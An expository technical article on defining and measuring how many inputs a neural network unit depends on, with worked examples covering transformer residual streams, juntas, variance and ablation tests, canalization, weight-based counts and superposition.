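# Counting the inputs that a continuous-valued network unit depends on

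## What a unit's inputs are, and why counting them needs a definition

An artificial neural network consists of many small functions, each of which takes a list of numbers and returns a single number. A unit is one of these returned numbers together with the function that computes it. The familiar kind is the neuron. Another is the learned feature, or latent, which researchers obtain by training a second network to re-describe the activity of the first. A unit in a current language model has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and people who study such models often want to know how many of them the unit depends on. Nearly always, the unit depends at least slightly on all of them, so a useful count requires deciding how much dependence counts. Different decisions can give very different numbers for the same unit.

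### From inputs to output

Take a neuron with inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Training gives each input a weight wᵢ, which may be positive or negative, and gives the unit as a whole a bias b. The unit first forms its pre-activation, the weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then applies a nonlinearity, a fixed function of one variable, to z. The simplest in common use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5, a bias of −1 and inputs 1, 0.4 and 2, the pre-activation is 2 − 0.4 + 1 − 1 = 1.6, and the output is also 1.6. If x₂ rises to 3, the pre-activation falls to −1 and the output to 0. A small change in any of the three inputs then leaves the output at 0. Whether an input affects the output can therefore depend on the values of the other inputs.

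GELU and Swish replace ReLU's corner with a smooth curve. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish multiplies z by a logistic function of z, which rises from 0 to 1. Many recent language models use gated units, which form two weighted sums of the same inputs, pass one through a nonlinearity and multiply the results. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several versions, including SwiGLU, which uses Swish and computes Swish(w·x) × (v·x), where w and v are two lists of weights and the dot stands for a weighted sum. At equal parameter count and computation, a model with SwiGLU layers reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for the ReLU version. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain. According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on saving computation in language models,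 gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU, and SwiGLU is the most widely adopted variant. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use it.

Gating affects the count because each input has two weights, one in the gate and one in the linear part, and the input's effect through either part scales with the current value of the other. Suppose the gate depends only on x₁ and the linear part only on x₂, so that y = Swish(x₁) × x₂. At x₁ = 0 the gate is 0, and x₂ has no effect. At x₁ = 3 the gate is about 2.86, and increasing x₂ by 1 changes the output by that amount. Anyone who inspected only the gate's weights would find a zero for x₂ and wrongly leave it out of the count.

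### The inputs of a neuron inside a transformer

A unit's inputs are harder to list in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, than in the networks discussed so far. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons. A neuron in one feed-forward layer has no dedicated connection to a neuron in the next. Instead, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding (the vector that represents the token). Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output back into it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding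 and the outputs of all earlier layers.

This vector has 2,880 coordinates in OpenAI's two open-weight models, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These coordinates are an arbitrary choice for a neuron's inputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation can still change how many coordinates a neuron depends on. For example, a neuron with input weights (1, 0) on a two-dimensional stream depends on one coordinate. After a 45-degree rotation its weights are roughly (0.71, 0.71), so it depends on two, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

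The alternative is to look through the stream to the components that wrote to it. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, do this for feed-forward (FFN) neurons. Each earlier component s, whether a neuron or one dimension of an attention layer's output, has an activation cₛ, a single number that varies with the text, and an output vector uₛ, which training has fixed. It adds cₛ times uₛ to the stream. Because the neuron's weighted sum is linear, it splits into one term per component:

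z = (c₁(w·u₁) + c₂(w·u₂) + …) / Z + b

Embeddings and earlier biases enter the sum in the same way, with an activation of 1. The number w·uₛ acts as the weight from component s to the neuron. Elhage and colleagues call such an effective weight a virtual weight, and rotating the stream does not change it. The model computes the normalising divisor Z from the spread of the whole stream.

This second list is much longer. GPT-2 small, the smallest model that Knittel and Pfister examine, has 12 layers, a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per layer. A neuron in its last layer takes in 768 coordinates, but 11 × 3,072 = 33,792 earlier neurons contribute to those coordinates, not counting the attention outputs. In the largest GPT-2, 300,800 earlier neurons contribute to 1,600 coordinates.

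Newer designs complicate the list again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the plain residual connection with manifold-constrained hyper-connections. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies models of this type, which carry and mix several parallel streams, and warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. The formula above would need reworking for such a model, and we would still have to decide what counts as dependence.

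### Exact dependence

In mathematics, a function depends on input i if changing xᵢ alone can change the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) states this definition for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. A bit can only change by flipping, so a Boolean function depends on bit i if flipping that bit flips the output for at least one setting of the other bits. The paper calls such a bit relevant. A function with at most k relevant inputs is a k-junta.

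Alternatively, a function is a k-junta if there is a set J of k inputs such that any two settings that agree on J give the same output. *Testing k-submodularity* (2026) uses this form for real-valued functions on a grid. The two definitions are equivalent as long as every combination of input values is possible. If J is the set of relevant inputs, two settings that agree on J differ only in irrelevant inputs. Changing those inputs one at a time turns the first setting into the second without changing the output. Conversely, if J determines the output, then changing an input outside J cannot change the output, so no input outside J is relevant.

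The definition is useful for Boolean functions with few relevant inputs. For example, a function of 100 bits that returns the majority vote of bits 3, 17 and 60 is a 3-junta, so its truth table shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 8. Which three bits matter is a definite fact, so an algorithm can search for them. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio study this search in *Learning functions of k relevant variables*, where the task is to learn a function from random examples when it depends on an unknown k of its n bits. Trying every set of k bits takes time of order nᵏ, and their method reduces the exponent to about 0.7k.

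A relevant bit in a small junta also has a non-negligible effect on the output. This effect is usually measured by the bit's influence, the probability that flipping the bit changes the output when all bits are random. *Local Correction of Juntas* (2011) observes that the influence of a bit in a k-junta depends on only 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs of settings, each pair differing only in that bit. A relevant bit changes the output on at least one pair, so its influence is at least 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With three relevant bits this minimum is 1/4 (in the majority vote each bit has influence 1/2), and with ten it is 1/512. For larger k, the influence can be negligible. For example, a function that returns 1 only when 100 bits are all 1 depends on every one of them, but each has an influence of only 1/2⁹⁹. Even for Boolean functions, then, the exact count is most informative when it is small.

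### Why the exact count fails for real-valued units

Nothing in the definition requires bits, and it carries over to a neuron word for word. But a real-valued unit has no floor under the effect of a relevant input. Consider

y = x₁ + 0.001 x₂

where the two inputs are independent and each has variance 1. If x₂ changes by 1, y changes by 0.001. That is a change, so the unit depends on x₂ and the exact count is 2. Yet the variance of y is 1 + 0.001² = 1.000001, and someone who drops x₂ altogether loses about one millionth of it. For almost any purpose the unit has one input.

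The count stays at 2 for any nonzero weight, even a billionth, and drops to 1 at exactly zero, although the function barely changes there. Nothing in ordinary training particularly favors a weight of exactly zero, so the exact count for an ordinary neuron will usually equal the length of its input list. In a transformer, a component with a virtual weight of zero can still shift the pre-activation slightly, because every component contributes to the stream from which the model computes Z, and Z rescales the other components' contributions.

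The problem arises because the output is continuous. Suppose the weights are still 1 and 0.001, but both inputs are bits and the unit returns 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The four possible sums are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, so the output always equals x₁. The exact count is now 1, because the threshold removes the effect of the small term. A ReLU can also remove a term's effect, but only where the pre-activation stays negative. Wherever the unit still responds to its inputs, it passes on small differences.

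Ignoring every input whose weight falls below some small value is not a reliable fix, because small inputs can add up. Suppose a thousand inputs, each with variance 1 and weight 0.001, replace x₂. If they vary independently, their joint contribution has a variance of only 0.001, and dropping them all does little harm, but if they rise and fall together, it has a variance of 1, as much as x₁ itself. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, which reports an attempt to train features with few connections, describes the typical latent as slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier latents, whose many weak connections can sum to a large effect.

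Trained networks also lack an obvious cutoff. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* scores the virtual weights of a one-layer transformer by how much each one changes the model's predictions. Among the weights that lead from a single input token to the output, the scores span ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that matter and those that do not. Across the whole model, removing the lowest-scoring 70% of weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error under natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Whether the model uses 30% or 15% of its virtual weights therefore depends on how much extra loss one is prepared to accept.

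### Why people want the count

Counting a unit's inputs is worth the trouble because the count affects how easily people can understand the unit. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* notes that a Python function with ten inputs is easier to understand than one with ten thousand. One can even write out a function of ten inputs, since a table of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows covers every case if each input is sorted into low, middle and high. With ten thousand inputs that each take only two values, the number of rows has more than three thousand digits. The same post predicts obvious gains in interpretability for features with fewer than about 20 connections, but not for those with hundreds.

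Some researchers have built networks differently in the hope of reading them in this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero, so that each neuron keeps only a few dozen connections instead of the thousands it would have in a normal network. The researchers traced how one such model closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, and found a circuit with two neurons and five channels of the residual stream. An exact count of connections is informative in these models because the training procedure created the zeros.

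Knittel and Pfister make the bolder proposal that even in ordinary networks, which were not trained to be sparse, each feed-forward neuron depends on only a small subset of the earlier neurons and attention outputs. Under the exact definition, this would be false of practically every neuron they examined. They test instead whether a neuron's pre-activation stays close to its true value when a chosen few components keep their real activations and all the others are set to their averages. This is a reasonable test, and their evidence is about that kind of dependence. The meaning of a claim that a network is internally sparse depends on how inputs are counted, and two such claims may use different definitions.

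Five families of methods count inputs in a way that tolerates small effects. The quickest uses only the weights. Variance methods measure the share of the output's variation that each input accounts for. Interaction measures detect inputs that matter only in combination with others. A fourth family searches for the smallest set of inputs that predicts the output to within a chosen error, which relaxes the exact junta to an approximate one. Ablation replaces inputs with other values and measures how much the output changes.

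## Choices to fix before measuring

All of these methods require the person counting to decide what the inputs are, which value of the unit to track, which data to use and how to measure error. That person must also decide whether one set of inputs has to serve for every example, and whether to look for inputs that are sufficient or inputs that are necessary. Changing only the error measure can move the count for one very simple unit from 0 to 998.

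### What counts as an input

For a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, the count is at most 33,792 if the inputs are earlier neurons and 768 if they are residual stream coordinates. Rotating the stream so that one axis lies along the neuron's weight vector reduces this maximum to 1, because the weighted sum is then a multiple of a single coordinate.

The number of input directions a function depends on does not change when the input space is rotated. De, Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Is your function low-dimensional?*, call a function a linear k-junta if it depends only on the input's projection onto some k-dimensional subspace. *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (2020) describes these functions as the real-valued counterpart of ordinary k-juntas on bits. For a single neuron, this count needs no measurement. An ordinary neuron depends on its (normalised) input only through w·x, so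 it is at most a linear 1-junta whatever its weights. A gated unit, with two weighted sums, is at most a linear 2-junta. Because the count is the same for a neuron with three large weights as for one with 700, anyone who wants to compare neurons has to commit to a particular list of inputs.

Listing earlier components has two advantages. The components are fixed parts of the model that a researcher can inspect one by one, and their virtual weights do not change when the residual stream is rotated. The drawback is that the list is long. Knittel and Pfister count this way and report the percentage of upstream components they keep. For a last-layer neuron in GPT-2 small, even 10% is more than 3,300 components, over four times the number of stream coordinates, which determine the pre-activation exactly.

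Knittel and Pfister also keep the token embedding in every test without counting it. This matters most in the first layer, where keeping only 1% of the components does little damage, apparently because the embeddings dominate. Counting the embedding's own dimensions could give a quite different result there.

A count can miss a unit's main inputs if it leaves out a kind of component. Each attention layer contains several heads, and some of them, called induction heads, continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks GPT-2's neurons by how strongly they feed five induction heads, and replaces the top-ranked neurons' activations with their averages. Doing this to the top 100 neurons removes 0.6% of the model's gain from induction. Doing it to the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removes 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of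 the same size. The heads' dependence on neurons is therefore spread over hundreds of them. But these heads take their input mainly from other heads, so a researcher who listed only neurons would miss the major inputs despite counting many minor ones.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

The pre-activation is the easier value to study, because it is a sum in which each input contributes its own term. The rest of the network, however, receives only the output, and the two can have different counts. Let x₁ be a fair bit, let x₂ be an independent standard normal variable, and let

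z = 8x₁ + x₂ − 8

The variance of z is 17, of which x₁ contributes 16, or 94%. After a ReLU, the output is 0 when x₁ is 0, because z is then near −8. When x₁ is 1, the output is x₂ if x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. On its own, x₁ explains only 19% of the output's variance. If we allow 10% of the variance to go unexplained, the pre-activation depends on one input and the output on two. With a bias of −20 instead of −8, the output would practically always be 0 and its count would be 0, while the count for the pre-activation would still be 1.

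*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that the values after the activation function in trained transformers are mostly zero, although nothing in training explicitly encourages this. Permanently inactive neurons do not explain it. If a ReLU neuron is usually off, a count of its inputs based on the pre-activation mostly measures variation that never reaches the next layer. Knittel and Pfister compare pre-activations, but they also check whether their approximate pre-activation separates the tokens on which the neuron's output exceeds 0.5 from the rest. This check is closer to what later layers receive.

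### Which data

The count depends on the examples, because an input that never varies across them cannot explain any variation. Suppose that y = 10x₁ + x₂, where x₁ is 1 on French text and 0 on English text, and x₂ is independent of the language and has variance 1. Suppose also that up to 5% of the variance of y may go unexplained.

- On a corpus that is half French, x₁ contributes 25 to the variance and x₂ contributes 1. The unit has one input, the language.
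- On a corpus that is 1% French, x₁ contributes 0.99, about as much as x₂, and the unit has two inputs.
- On English text alone, x₁ is constant. The unit has one input again, but this time it is x₂.

The choice of prompts also affects the results of experiments on language models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss overwriting some of a model's activations with those from a run on another prompt. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that handle the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt identifies those that handle the language. They warn that such results don't show how the model behaves outside the chosen prompts.

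A broad sample of text suits a claim about what a neuron does in general, although inputs that matter only on rare text will barely affect the average. Data from a single task suits a claim about how the model performs that task. Knittel and Pfister use MiniPile, a varied collection of text. They estimate averages and variances on one part of it and run their tests on another, so that the sets of inputs they choose do not merely fit one sample.

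Theorists usually draw every input independently, which makes the mathematics tractable and suits a Boolean function that comes without any data. But real inputs are often correlated, so independent draws can produce combinations that the network never receives. *Optimal Bounds on Approximation of Submodular and XOS Functions by Juntas* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2013) proves that certain functions of independent bits are close to small juntas, but notes that the related task of learning such functions from examples becomes intractable for some distributions that concentrate on a sparse set of points. A theorem about independent inputs therefore gives little assurance about how a neuron behaves on text.

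### How much error, and of what kind

Suppose a unit returns the average of 1,000 independent fair bits. All the bits matter equally, so it makes no difference which ones we keep, and the best guess for each missing bit is 0.5. The number of bits we must keep to predict the unit's output depends on the standard the prediction must meet.

| Requirement | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error at most 0.05 | 0 |
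| Mean absolute error at most 0.05 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true output at least 0.9 | 810 |
| Worst-case error at most 0.05 | 900 |
| Correct on whether the average exceeds 0.5, 90% of the time | about 905 |
| Unexplained variance at most 5% of the output's variance | 950 |
| Root-mean-square error at most 5% of the output's standard deviation | 998 |

The zeros arise because the output hardly varies. Its standard deviation is 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016, so a constant guess of 0.5 meets a tolerance of 0.05. Each bit contributes a thousandth of the output's variance, so leaving at most 5% of that variance unexplained means keeping 950 bits. The last row is stricter because 5% of a standard deviation is 0.25% of a variance. In the worst case, the missing bits are all off in the same direction, and a hundred of them can shift the average by 0.05.

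Under an absolute tolerance, adding inputs to an average can lower the count, because the output varies less. At a root-mean-square error of 0.05, estimating the average of 50 fair bits requires knowing 25 of them, while estimating the average of 100 requires knowing none.

Feldman and Vondrák consider functions of bits with values between 0 and 1 and allow a root-mean-square error of ε. They show that a linear function of this kind can be approximated from at most on the order of 1/ε² inputs, however many it has. For submodular functions, in which each added element brings diminishing returns, they prove almost the same bound, with an extra factor of log(1/ε). Such strong bounds are possible partly because a constant may already approximate a unit well when the unit spreads its dependence over many inputs, and a constant is a junta of zero variables. The numerical factors in such bounds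 can be large. A preliminary theorem in *Testing k-submodularity*, for a related class of functions, guarantees an error of at most ε/2 with (32/ε²) × log(8n/ε²) of n inputs. For an error of 0.05, ε is 0.1 and the first factor alone is 3,200, so the theorem is of no use for a unit with a thousand inputs.

Even "relative error" is ambiguous, because error can be measured relative to the output's size or to its variance. Feldman and Vondrák also study approximations that stay within a given factor of the true value on nearly all inputs. For the average of 1,000 bits, the constant 0.55 is between 1 and 1.25 times the true value on more than 99.9% of inputs, so the count is again 0. Limiting error relative to size is a much weaker requirement here than limiting it relative to variance.

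When comparing neurons, it is better to measure error relative to the variance of each neuron's activation. Doubling a ReLU neuron's weights and bias while halving its output vector leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but it doubles every absolute error in the neuron's activation. An absolute tolerance makes sense when we know how large an error the later layers can absorb.

Correlation and on/off tests also miss some errors. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and correlation ignores any constant shift or rescaling of the prediction. Plain accuracy is misleading for a neuron that fires on 2% of tokens, because always guessing "off" is right 98% of the time and uses no inputs. Knittel and Pfister avoid this problem with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one. A constant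 guess scores only 0.5, but AUROC still ignores how strongly the neuron fires.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that a pass/fail measure can give all the credit to the one component that happens to push the result over a threshold, and none to others that contributed as much. They suggest thinking in terms of a curve of performance recovered against set size. This curve is more informative than a single count because readers can apply their own tolerance to it.

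### One set for every example, or a set for each

So far, the same set of inputs has had to work for every example. Biologists who model gene regulation have developed a count that allows a different set for each example. They work with Boolean networks, in which each gene is either on or off and a truth table gives its next state from the states of other genes. An input is canalizing if one of its values determines the output regardless of the other inputs. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2025) traces the term to the geneticist Conrad Waddington, who proposed canalization in the 1940s to explain how embryos develop reliably despite mutations and a changing environment.

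Reichhardt and Bassler extended the idea to groups of inputs that settle the output together. Building on their work, *Canalization and control in automata networks* (Marques-Pita and Rocha, 2013) defines effective connectivity as the average number of inputs one needs to know to determine the output. To calculate it for a two-input OR, one replaces as many inputs as possible in each of the four truth-table rows with a wildcard, written #, such that the remaining inputs still guarantee the output. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, which gives the pattern (1, #). Likewise, x₂ = 1 gives (#, 1). An output of 0 requires both inputs to be 0, so (0, 0) has no wildcard. Three rows therefore have one wildcard each and the fourth has none, an average of 0.75. Subtracting this from the two inputs gives an effective connectivity of 1.25.

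The global count for the same function is 2, because no single input settles all four rows. The gap between the two counts grows with more inputs. An OR of n bits has an effective connectivity of 1 + (n − 1)/2ⁿ and a global count of n. For three bits, the effective connectivity is still 1.25 and the global count is 3; for ten bits, they are about 1.01 and 10. Parity, which returns 1 when an odd number of bits are 1, has no redundancy of this kind (Correia, Gates and colleagues, 2018, *CANA*), so its effective connectivity equals its number of inputs.

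Two conventions affect the result. Marques-Pita and Rocha weight every row of the truth table equally, which amounts to assuming the inputs are independent fair bits. If each input of the two-input OR is 1 only 10% of the time, both are 0 in 81% of cases, and the average rises to 1.81. When several patterns fit the same row, Marques-Pita and Rocha use the one with the most wildcards, whereas Correia and colleagues average over the patterns to score individual inputs.

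The second convention makes a difference in one of Kadelka's examples, which compares two functions of five bits. The first returns 1 if x₁ is 1 or if an odd number of the other four bits are 1. The second returns 1 if at least two bits are 1. The global count is 5 for both, but Kadelka's redundancy figures imply that one needs 3.1 inputs on average for the first function and 2.4 for the second, although only the first has a canalizing input. Taking the most wildcards would reduce 3.1 to 2.75, so the first function would still need more inputs.

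Evidence suggests that the average reflects a real property of a network. In *Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks*, Manicka, Marques-Pita and Rocha (2021) generated 266,400 random Boolean networks and tried to predict whether small disturbances would die out or spread. A classifier that used only effective connectivity reached an AUROC of about 0.88, while one that used only the number of wired inputs per node scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

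Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) define both kinds of set in general terms in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A local sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the current output, and a global sufficient reason is a set that does this for every example. They prove that there is only one minimal global set, but that a single example can have exponentially many minimal local ones. For instance, either input alone is sufficient in the OR at (1, 1). Even a complete list of small local sets therefore does not show which input the unit "really" used.

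For a real-valued unit, a count per example also needs a tolerance, since otherwise nearly every input would be necessary for every example. Knittel and Pfister choose one fixed set per neuron and note that sets chosen separately for each input might be smaller. They also note that many of the chosen neurons are inactive at any given time. If a set contains 10% of the earlier neurons and 5% of neurons are active, only about 0.5% are both in the set and active. This figure is not comparable to effective connectivity, because an inactive input can still carry information. For example, when an OR returns 0, both inputs are inactive, but one must know both to be sure of the output.

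### Enough, or indispensable

A set of inputs is sufficient if it reproduces the output without the others. An input is necessary if removing it damages the output. Counts based on these two definitions can differ when inputs are redundant. Suppose that a unit computes x₁ OR x₂ and that x₂ always equals x₁ in the available data. Either input predicts the output perfectly, so the smallest sufficient set has one member. Setting either input to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal, so the number of necessary inputs is 0. This result depends on the replacement value, since setting x₁ to 1 would hold the output at 1. Under the exact definition, the unit still depends on both inputs, so the count is 2.

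The counts differ even when the inputs are independent. Bassan and colleagues call an input necessary for an example if it belongs to every sufficient set, and prove that this holds exactly when changing that input alone can change the output. For a two-input OR, both inputs are necessary at (0, 0), one is necessary at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), and none is necessary at (1, 1). The average number of necessary inputs over these four cases is 1, while the effective connectivity is 1.25.

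Activation patching has two directions, which correspond to this distinction. Heimersheim and Nanda start from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run and tests necessity. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run and tests sufficiency. In an AND of two components, corrupting either one breaks the result, but restoring only one does not repair it, so noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. In an OR, the results are reversed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this disagreement to classify connections. Those that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to "adders", which sum their inputs.

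A neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, so testing those inputs for necessity and for sufficiency gives the same result. The nonlinearity can then turn that sum into either an OR gate or an AND gate. With two binary inputs and weights of 1, a unit that fires when the sum exceeds 0.5 computes OR, and one that fires when the sum exceeds 1.5 computes AND. Whether necessity and sufficiency diverge can therefore depend on the bias alone.

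Larger components show the same pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which take over part of a task when researchers disable the head that normally does it. In one study the backups made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only the remaining 0.3 and understated the disabled head's importance. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows in an idealised model that this problem is general. Patching depends on how much a component's signal differs between two inputs, while ablation depends on how much the component contributes to one of them, and neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, even though removing any one may have no effect.

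A direct test of sufficiency disables everything outside a chosen set. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) does this in a protein model by setting every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the behaviour remains. Knittel and Pfister apply the same logic to single neurons, using averages instead of zeros, and state that their results establish sufficiency but not necessity. A neuron that passes their test with one small set might also pass with another set that has no members in common with the first.

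## Counting from the weights, and why weight sparsity misleads

The cheapest way to count a unit's inputs is to look at its weights and run nothing. One can count the weights that are not exactly zero, or those whose size exceeds a threshold, such as a tenth of the largest. The participation ratio avoids the threshold and turns any list of non-negative scores a₁, …, aₙ into one number:

participation ratio = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

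The ratio equals k when k scores are equal and the rest are zero, and it always lies between 1 and n. For weights, the usual scores are the squares wᵢ². Weights of 3, 1 and 1 have squares 9, 1 and 1, which gives 11²/83, or about 1.46. This unit has three nonzero weights, only one of which is more than half the largest.

None of these counts needs data. Virtual weights also depend only on the trained model, so anyone with the model can compute them once and reuse them. Knittel and Pfister find that most virtual weights are close to zero, and use them as a first indication of which components might matter. But near-zero values are weak evidence of sparsity, because two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.04. The participation ratio can also mislead. If a neuron's weights follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about a third of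 their number, so a neuron with 768 random weights has a ratio of about 256 even though training has not selected any of its inputs.

A weight of exactly zero is much better evidence, because it rules out any direct dependence on that input, whatever the data or the bias. In a gated unit, both of the input's weights have to be zero. The number of nonzero weights is therefore an upper limit on the count, which is useful in the sparse models described earlier. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares such a model with an ordinary one that predicts text equally well, and finds that the circuits for particular tasks are roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse one. However, such circuits can be unfaithful to what the model computes, according to a replication by Drori that Turner, Wu and Batson cite in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

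### Rescaling an input changes the count

Suppose one of a unit's inputs is a length. If the length is in metres and has a weight of 2, then switching to millimetres multiplies the input by 1,000, and a weight of 0.002 keeps the unit's output the same. In general, for any c other than zero,

wx = (w/c) × (cx)

so one can scale an input up by c and its weight down by c without changing the function. The number of nonzero weights stays the same too. The participation ratio and the number of weights above a threshold can both change, which means that neither is a property of the function. They describe the function together with a choice of units for its inputs.

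The scale of activations in a ReLU network is arbitrary in the same way, even though training sets it rather than a person. Because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a neuron in the next layer had ten incoming weights of 1. After the rescaling, one of those weights is 10 and the other nine are still 1, so the neuron's participation ratio falls from 10 to 1.19.

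Choosing a separate factor for each upstream neuron can make all nonzero incoming weights equal in size, which raises the ratio to the number of nonzero weights. It can also make one weight far larger than the rest, which brings the ratio as close to 1 as desired. A neuron with a thousand nonzero weights can therefore have almost any ratio from 1 to 1,000 in networks that behave identically.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, is smallest for a ReLU neuron at the scale where its incoming and outgoing weights have the same sum of squares. This makes the ratio less arbitrary in practice, but it doesn't make the weights comparable, because that scale depends on all the neuron's connections to the next layer, and neurons whose weights are balanced this way can still differ greatly in how much their activations vary.

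GELU and Swish lack ReLU's scaling property, but transformers that use them have other places to rescale. In a gated unit, one can scale the linear part up and the output vector down. In GPT-2's attention layers, one can scale up the weights that produce a dimension of the output and scale down the vector that this dimension writes to the stream. If one leaves the output vectors at their new length, either change shrinks the component's virtual weights to later neurons. The component's activation grows by the same factor, so the model's predictions stay the same.

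Researchers also routinely rescale weights. GPT-2 multiplies each coordinate of the normalised stream by a learned gain before a neuron receives it. Knittel and Pfister absorb these gains into the neuron's weights. Someone who counted stream coordinates without absorbing the gains would get a different participation ratio for the same neuron. Turner and colleagues trained features on inputs that they had centred and normalised one dimension at a time, then folded the normalising constants into the weights so that the features would accept raw activations. A feature's weights before and after that step describe the same computation but can have different ratios.

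The resulting error can go in either direction. Consider two linear units, each with ten independent inputs:

| Weights | Standard deviations of the inputs | Ratio from squared weights | Ratio from variance shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then nine of 1 | 0.01, then nine of 1 | 1.19 | 9.02 |
| ten of 1 | 10, then nine of 0.1 | 10 | 1.002 |

An input contributes its squared weight times its variance to the output's variance, and its variance share is that contribution divided by the output's variance. In the unit with one large weight, the squared weights are 100 for one input and 1 for each of the other nine, so the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is 109²/10,009 = 1.19. But the input with the large weight has a variance of only 0.0001, so it contributes 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, while each of the others contributes 1. The same ratio computed from the contributions is 9.01²/9.0001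 = 9.02. Keeping only the input with the large weight would explain about 0.1% of the output's variance.

In the unit with equal weights, the first input contributes 100 to the variance and the others 0.01 each, which gives a count of 100.09²/10,000.0009 = 1.002. Counting from the weights would give ten equally important inputs, but the first one alone explains 99.9% of the variance. Changing an input's units doesn't change its variance contribution, because the squared weight falls by the same factor as the variance rises.

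### Inputs that act as a bias, and units that never fire

A large weight on an input that hardly varies acts like a bias. Suppose an input has mean 5, standard deviation 0.01 and weight 2. Its contribution to the pre-activation has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.02, so deleting the input and adding 10 to the bias would barely change the pre-activation. If the unit's only other input has weight 1 and standard deviation 1, the near-constant input has the larger weight but contributes only 0.04% of the variance.

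A more complicated case turned up in the model that Turner and colleagues studied. One of its learned features fires on newline characters, mostly inside blocks of code that declare variables. The largest positive weights into this feature come from token positions, which suggests that it tracks where in the text a token stands. It does not. Information about position reaches the feature by two routes, directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Across 271 passages, one fell by 0.993 for each unit by which the other rose. What remains is roughly constant, and at most about 30% of what the feature needs in order to fire. (Cancellation of this kind arises only when inputs are correlated.)

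The inputs that matter to this feature are less obvious from its weights. Attention provides a signal that the surrounding text is code, both at newlines and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens raise the amount of signal the feature needs, so it fires only at newlines. The newline's own weight is positive but small, and it ranks far down among many of similar size. Someone who listed the ten largest positive weights would name the wrong inputs and miss the mechanism.

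Weight counts are also misleading for units whose bias keeps them permanently off, because their output doesn't depend on any input. A ReLU unit with ten independent standard normal inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −20 fires about once in eight billion examples. The participation ratio of its weights is still 10, because the formula doesn't include the bias.

### Weights forced by superposition

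Language models appear to represent many more features than their residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so a unit that responds to one feature's direction also has nonzero effective weights from others. These interference weights exist because features share dimensions, and they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

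Three features in a two-dimensional stream make a small example. Let their directions be 120 degrees apart and let a unit have input weights along the direction of x₁. The dot products give it virtual weights of 1, −0.5 and −0.5:

y = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃)

The unit has three nonzero weights and a participation ratio of exactly 2, but it depends on only one input if the features are never negative and at most one is active at a time. When x₁ is active, the output is x₁. When x₂ or x₃ is active, the pre-activation is negative and the output is 0, so y always equals x₁. The other two weights affect the output only if features occur together. For instance, if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the output drops to 0.5.

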